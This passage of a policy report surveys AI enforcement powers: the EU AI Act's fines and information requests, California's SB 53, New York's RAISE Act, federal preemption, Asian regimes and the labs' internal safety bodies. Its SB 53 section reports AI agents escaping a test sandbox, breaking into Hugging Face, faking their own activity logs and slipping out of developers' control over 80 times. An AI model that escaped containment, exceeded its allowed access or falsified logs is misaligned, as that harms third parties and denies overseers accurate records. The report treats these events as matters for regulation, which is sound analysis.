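The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The order to reduce a systemic risk is the slowest to obtain because the Commission must first carry out an evaluation. It can order a withdrawal without one if that is "necessary and appropriate", a broad standard that a provider would probably dispute.

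A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments. The Commission can make them binding and close the case, then reopen it if the provider breaks them. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules. A settlement can reduce a risk sooner than litigation would, but outsiders may never learn whether the company broke the law.

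The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the company must appear at first sight to have broken the Act (a "prima facie infringement").

This is the EU's closest equivalent to the American order against Fable 5. The main difference is that the Commission would have to identify an apparent breach of a published law. But the power may be open to challenge. The regulation is based on two articles that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and a provider could argue that neither article authorises a ban on sales.

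### Calculating a fine

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to answer a request, refuses access to a model or disobeys an order. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the most it can charge is

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 0.03 × T,

where T is the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The two amounts are equal when turnover is €500 million. The fixed sum sets the limit below that point, and the percentage sets it above.

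| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing to provide information or access. The current text of Article 101 has no lower maximum for such refusals, so a company can't reduce the maximum fine it faces by withholding evidence of a breach.

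These are maximums, and the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine of €600 million equals only about eleven days of turnover. Delaying an important model by a month could cost the company more than the fine. The limit also lags behind a fast-growing developer's income because it is based on the previous year's turnover.

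Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see every document that the findings mention, except for confidential passages. A limited number of its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file unredacted. If the Commission imposes a fine, the provider can challenge it at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

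The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or other step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A company that heard nothing more from the Commission in the autumn of 2026 could still receive a fine in the 2030s for what it did that summer.

### What signing the code of practice changes

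The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out ways to meet the Act's duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Soares reports that Meta has not signed and that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the code of practice. Meta must find its own way to show that it meets every duty, and xAI must do so for its transparency and copyright duties. Signing mainly affects how the Commission treats a company. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, and warns other providers to expect more requests, with more detailed questions.

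Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but does not guarantee a reduction. A company that kept most of its commitments could reasonably ask for a lower fine. Signing the code and then ignoring it might make a company look worse than if it had never signed.

A company of Meta's size can easily answer extra questions, so the code will put pressure on it only if the Commission asks those questions and tests the answers. Companies that sign the code can still receive formal requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic both have.

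### The first requests

The Commission had sent its first requests by 26 August 2026, when Borak (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Mondaq and the trade site Forkast give 29 August, which can't be right given the MLex report.

The confusion may come from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, who posted about enforcing the Act on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes the post and a further confirmation from the Commission on 1 September. Neither gives the day the letters went out, so Mätzler's date is the best available.

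The requests went to two groups. The first consisted of selected developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv interview with Virkkunen, reports that the Commission asked them about:

- cybersecurity and the physical protection of their infrastructure;
- measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
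- the access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

AISI doesn't publish how each developer responds to its findings, but the Commission can now require developers to explain what they did with outside advice. The public will benefit only if the Commission releases at least a summary of their explanations.

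The second group received questions about copyright. Mondaq describes it as more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier used the figure of more than 30 for both subjects together, so the exact size of each group is unclear.

Regnier would not name the recipients. He said these were simple requests and that dialogue with all the companies continued, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already held close talks with some of them.

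In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests to Chinese companies matter because the American review of new models has little power over developers in China. EU law covers these developers if they put their models on the European market. A company with few customers or assets in Europe might still refuse to answer, and the Commission would then struggle to collect a fine.

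The Commission took a firmer tone in September, when a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had broken into outside systems. It has not published the replies to the August requests or announced that any company missed a deadline.

The copyright requests will be easier for outsiders to assess, because the Act requires companies to publish their training summaries. If many of the missing summaries appear in the coming months, the requests will probably be part of the reason. Improvements in security are harder to see, because a developer that strengthens its defences in response to the Commission's questions has good reason to keep the details secret.

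### Which cases go to national authorities

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but it shares supervision of AI systems with the member states. The AI Office supervises a system when the same company supplies both the system and the model inside it. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use.

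The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models. If an unrelated company builds a recruitment tool on one of those models, a national authority supervises the tool while the Commission remains responsible for the model. If the national authority suspects the model is at fault, it can ask the Commission to use its powers, but it cannot order OpenAI to change the model under these rules.

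Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* covers missing documentation, copyright, cybersecurity and systemic risks. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, it must hear the complainant before dropping the case. But these companies may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on, and they cannot complain anonymously. The Office has a separate, anonymous channel for whistleblowers, who are more likely to know how a developer tests its models.

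Many member states have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point, although the deadline was 2 August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, citing the European Parliament's think tank). Naming a contact point is a small administrative task, so countries that had not done it seem unlikely to have hired and trained many investigators, though some may have caught up since March.

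The delay matters less than it might have because the rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that they will apply from December 2027 to systems such as those used in recruitment, and from August 2028 to high-risk systems inside regulated products.

The Commission is not fully ready for its share of this work either. In November 2026, its procedural rules for cases about AI systems were still a draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on that draft.

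Because the Commission alone enforces the rules for AI models, a developer cannot avoid enforcement by putting its European headquarters in a lenient country. Christoph contrasts this with EU data-protection law, where national authorities differ in their resources and in how they apply the rules. The drawback of this arrangement is that no other authority can step in if the Commission decides not to act.

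### Dialogue or early enforcement?

The Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and expects to hold more of them now that it has formal powers. Engineers may speak more frankly in these dialogues than in a formal answer, as with AISI's voluntary testing. Dialogues also take fewer staff than a case that has to withstand a court challenge.

The record before August gives this approach some support, though dialogue without the threat of enforcement worked mainly with companies that were already willing to cooperate. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model before anyone could require it, as TVN24's *Giganci AI w dialogu z UE* reported. But after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission could not yet say whether the company would do the same. In March, an AI Office official complained that larger providers were reluctant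 to share information, even the summary of training content that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026). More than 30 companies had not published that summary by August.

Supporters of early enforcement point to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The law took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and it later did the same against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the platforms still took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. This is plausible, but Christoph gives no measure of the change.

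The summer's break-ins strengthened the case. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few developers of the most capable models without waiting for a major incident.

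In November three campaign groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), their main concern is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The EU therefore needs people who can check those declarations.

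Moving too fast is also risky, because if a court annulled the Commission's first major decision over weak evidence, other developers would have less reason to fear the next one. An evaluation avoids much of this risk by giving the Commission its own evidence before it accuses anyone. If a developer refused to provide access, that would also be easier to prove in court than a failure to reduce a complicated risk. An evaluation is the most useful next step with any developer whose written answers leave serious doubts.

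Even that power is limited, because the Act's rules apply only to models that a provider has placed on the EU market. In September 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so the Commission might have had no right to demand access to it. A developer can therefore keep its most powerful model away from European testers by not offering it in the EU.

President Trump's threats over the Google fine in July give the Commission a reason to hesitate, but they have not ended enforcement against American companies. The Commission questioned American AI developers a few weeks later, and in September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its own services. Requests for information are a mild measure, though, and the Commission has yet to decide whether to fine an American AI developer or withdraw its model.

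The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November may ease the pressure slightly. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that EU officials hoped a weakened president would make a global agreement on AI easier. But Congress does not control how the president responds to a European fine, so the risk of retaliation remains.

Slow recruitment is a more immediate limit. The AI Office began enforcing the Act while still recruiting about 40 contract staff, with applications due on 8 September. A request for 38 more posts depends on the EU's 2027 budget. A small team can send the same questions to 30 companies in a day, but needs much longer to check the answers or test a frontier model.

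Either political caution or a shortage of staff could explain why the Office has so far made many requests but announced no evaluation. A shortage of staff will become a less convincing explanation as the new recruits start work. If the Office has its evaluators and test environments in place by late 2027 and still hasn't demanded access to a model that worries it, political caution will be the more likely reason.

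## Which US states and other countries can penalise a developer?

California has been able to fine large frontier developers since 1 January 2026, and New York will be able to from 1 January 2027. The maximum fines are tiny for companies of this size, so both states' laws rely mainly on requiring developers to publish and report information. China can suspend an AI service, South Korea has put its small fines on hold, and Japan's AI law has no penalties.

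### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

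A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a model, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

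When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets a different "reasonable schedule". They give California limited information about unreleased models, which the EU's rules largely don't cover.

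SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and sets no minimum level of safety for models. A company can loosen its thresholds later, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

### Incidents, employees and fines

Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident:

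- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

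The office runs an online portal for these reports that the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the office will produce a yearly summary, but Johnson (2025) points out that it will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

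SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a breach of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team has weaker protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law, although that engineer may be the first to notice it.

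Under SB 53, a large frontier developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but they face no civil penalty under the law. This would include a start-up that raised enough money to train a very large model before it had many customers.

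SB 53 gives California two of the five powers, to obtain information and to penalise. It does not let the state test a model, set conditions on its release or stop it.

### An attack below the threshold

The first major test of the law's reporting threshold came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was not catastrophic.

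The deception clause is harder to dismiss. It excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. In late August, after Snow had given the state's view, the research non-profit METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state could still argue that the faked logs did not materially increase catastrophic risk, but the question is less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggested.

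SB 53 also has no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, according to a comparison with the EU AI Act by Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues. OpenAI has since told the Attorney General that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint against the company. A regulator that saw 80 small failures together might reasonably expect a large one.

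OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would come much closer to covering the July attack. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to take up that definition themselves.

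### Complaints and lawsuits

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known complaint in February 2026, about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that under OpenAI's safety framework, this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

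OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber capability could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI may always have meant this. But SB 53 holds a company to a framework that the company wrote itself, and vague wording makes a breach harder to prove. Developers that want to avoid penalties therefore have a reason to promise less and use vaguer wording.

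On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, both based on laws that do not mention AI. One alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about how safely OpenAI tests its models, and the other a public nuisance. OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

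California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants injunctions, which could set rules for how the company tests its models. SB 53, the state's AI law, provides for injunctions only in whistleblower cases. California's older laws may therefore give Bonta more control over a developer than SB 53 does. His separate agreements with OpenAI over its corporate restructuring may do so too.

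### Eight minutes of revenue

SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so it took in that amount about every eight minutes. For a company that only just counts as large under the law, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. The EU's maximum fine, by contrast, rises with turnover.

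A $1 million fine and some bad publicity may be enough to make a large developer publish a framework or file an incident report, because doing so costs it very little. They are much less likely to make it follow its framework when that means postponing a major release.

The reporting duties may therefore matter more than the penalty. Once a company has published its framework, employees, journalists and rivals can compare it with what the company does. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published its rules and a safety report on the model. These documents can also be used as evidence in cases under other laws with stronger remedies.

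Information can also help legislators write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The report says SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence and giving public bodies a way to check it. Some of its contributors and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

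Checking compliance is the weakest part of this plan. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not authorise it to inspect a company or demand the documents behind a summary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying. Attorney General Rob Bonta can issue subpoenas, but these can be slow. His office said in November that OpenAI still hadn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

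Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's modest scope on the grounds that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets the state base its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This was a reasonable case for starting with a narrow law, but it is a weaker reason to leave the reporting threshold alone now that an autonomous attack on another company has fallen below it.

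Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim and had an interest in being proved right. An audit might have found the flaws in OpenAI's testing environment, but nobody can know whether it would have found them in time.

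### New York's new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that the changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

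The table compares the two laws. It also draws on CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and international rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
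| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for some employees | None |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | Optional, but the developer must disclose it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones, and $1,000 a day for missing filings |

New York's main advantage is a dedicated regulator. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, will administer the Act and can make rules under it. The office could probably clarify a vague reporting duty after an incident like July's without a new statute. Davis Polk says it will also enforce certain provisions. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*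 (2026), written before the final amendments, describes the state's attorney general as the main enforcer.

The office has no record yet, and how well it works will depend largely on whom it hires. Bank supervisors know how to make a reluctant company produce documents, but they are less likely to know whether a developer's test for biological risk is any good.

Illinois went further than either state in 2026 when it passed SB 315, the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). That September, California created a registry of AI auditors and set standards for their independence, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports, so it now has part of what it would need to require audits too. But CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer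 frontier bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The states demand information and, in one case, audits, but leave decisions about release to the companies.

### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law could override all these state laws, which is known as preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and then dropped it. When supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill that November, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, according to *Bonta Sounds Alarm* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office.

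The Trump administration has also tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, suggested that it might use its authority to preempt them. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with laws the administration considered onerous.

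An executive order can direct federal lawyers and some federal money, but it cannot repeal a state statute. The administration acknowledged this in March 2026, when it sent Congress proposals for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws, then lost its Democratic support.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Conflicting state rules are a serious problem in some areas of AI law, but less so for frontier models, because New York deliberately copied much of California's law. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband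 Breakfast, 2026) reports that Wiener has said SB 53 would make a good national standard.

The elections of November 2026 made broad preemption much less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. These attorneys general cannot enforce a law like SB 53 unless their states pass one, but every state has consumer-protection law, and they could follow the example of Bonta's suit.

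The FRONTIER Act is the bill to watch. Democrat Lori Trahan wrote it with Republican Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

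This approach would make federal law a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but the federal deadline would override California's 15-day one. Comparing whole laws would be harder, because New York has the shorter deadline but California protects whistleblowers. The bill would need to specify whether courts should compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

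The bill would also need Republican votes, because even with every Democrat's support it would be four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate. Trump could also veto it, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The most likely outcome for the next two years is that Congress passes neither broad preemption nor a strong federal floor, and the state laws stay in force.

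### China, South Korea and Japan

China regulates AI models mainly through agencies that already existed. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads this work alongside the police and industry ministries. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms. They can also order changes, and suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

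The regulator uses its powers on a far larger scale than any Western body. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. This oversight is enforceable, but much of it serves a different purpose from SB 53. The same measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a count of enforcement actions includes censorship as well as safety. They also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they might not cover an accident during an internal test, like OpenAI's in July.

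South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. Like California, Korea sets the computing threshold for its safety duties at 10^26 operations. If a developer neglects those duties, the ministry must first order it to comply and can fine it only if it disobeys.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), roughly what Anthropic earns in nine seconds. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year for fines, so their effect will not be visible before 2027. The power to order a developer to stop a violation is more useful, although a foreign developer that defied such an order would risk little more than its reputation and its Korean customers.

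Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025, relies on persuasion. It set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister, and lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance. The Act requires companies to cooperate but sets no penalty if they don't. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked the social media company X to improve the safeguards on its chatbot Grok, which users had prompted to make sexualised images of real people.

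A Japanese company that depends on good relations with its ministry has strong reasons to comply with such a request. An American frontier developer has fewer, and if it refused, the Japanese government could penalise it only under another law, such as the one on personal data.

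## Can a company's own safety body stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. In 2025 OpenAI promised two state attorneys general that the committee would keep this power. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks that promise, but they cannot make the committee block a particular model. At the other large American developers, executives normally make the final decision.

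### Who decides at each company

The table compares the main internal safety bodies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer are based on the safety frameworks these companies published in 2025.

| Company | Body | Who appoints it | Power over a release | Who can overrule or abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Can require safeguards or halt the release | The nonprofit's board, within the limits of its agreements with two states |
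| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees choose new ones | None directly, but it elects most of the company's board | The founders and employees, if they vote together |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Decides jointly with the chief executive | The company's board |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council, and Responsibility and Safety Council | The company | Judge whether safeguards are adequate | Google's management |
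| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance | The company | Make the final decision | Senior management |
| Meta | A leadership team | The company | Approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards | Senior management |
| xAI | Individual "risk owners" | The company | None stated | Senior management |

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. That company is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. According to The Decoder, its members in 2024 were Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs it, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. Senior managers brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.

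Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed the testimony but pointed out that OpenAI had not explained when or why the delays happened.

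Sworn testimony is better evidence than a company's press release. But if nobody resisted, the committee has not yet shown that it can block a model OpenAI's executives are determined to release.

The committee also depends on the company for its information. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, and its members work part-time. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A committee in this position may not know which tests to request, even though it can easily ask for more.

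Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The company must tell the trust in advance about certain major corporate changes. The trust can influence a release only through the directors it elects. Those directors could replace the chief executive, but doing so takes far longer than a typical dispute over a launch date.

The trust's power is also limited, which matters more as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. Under the proposed structure, chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders would control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and management would keep running the company day to day, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders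 and employees could together overrule the trust, and that the trust would run Anthropic only once enough founders had left. He thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a direct role in individual releases. Under the company's 2025 policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and told the board and the trust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish now holds the post. A co-founder may find it easier than an ordinary employee to disagree with Amodei, the chief executive, but he also has a large financial interest in the company's success.

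Anthropic has held models back. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among the decisions that cost the company money. The delay shows that Anthropic's management will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but it leaves open whether any body inside the company could have forced the delay if Amodei had opposed it.

At Google DeepMind, senior staff run the two councils. The company's framework requires a governance body to approve the safety case for a model that reaches a dangerous capability level, but it names the councils only as examples. Google could therefore give the decision to another group without breaking the framework. Microsoft and Meta leave the decision to executives, who weigh safety against the same business pressures as other managers. xAI's framework assigns particular risks to individual employees and does not set up a committee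 that could veto a release.

None of these four companies appears to have published a case in which one of its safety bodies blocked a model. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases, but it may have been bypassed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft initially disputed this.

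### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

OpenAI is answerable to the attorneys general of Delaware and California because it began as a charity. It registered as a nonprofit in Delaware in 2015 and has its headquarters in California, and both states supervise charitable assets. In October 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also reviewed the plan.

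The attorneys general of California and Delaware could both have objected to OpenAI's restructuring, so the company had a strong reason to negotiate. In September 2025 they told its board that their offices would require and enforce safe deployment, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge, and the two states allowed the restructuring that October.

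The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the terms on safety:

- The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security matters, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation gives the committee an effective right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security.
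- The committee's chair does not sit on the corporation's board but can attend all its meetings and sees the information its directors receive.
- The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

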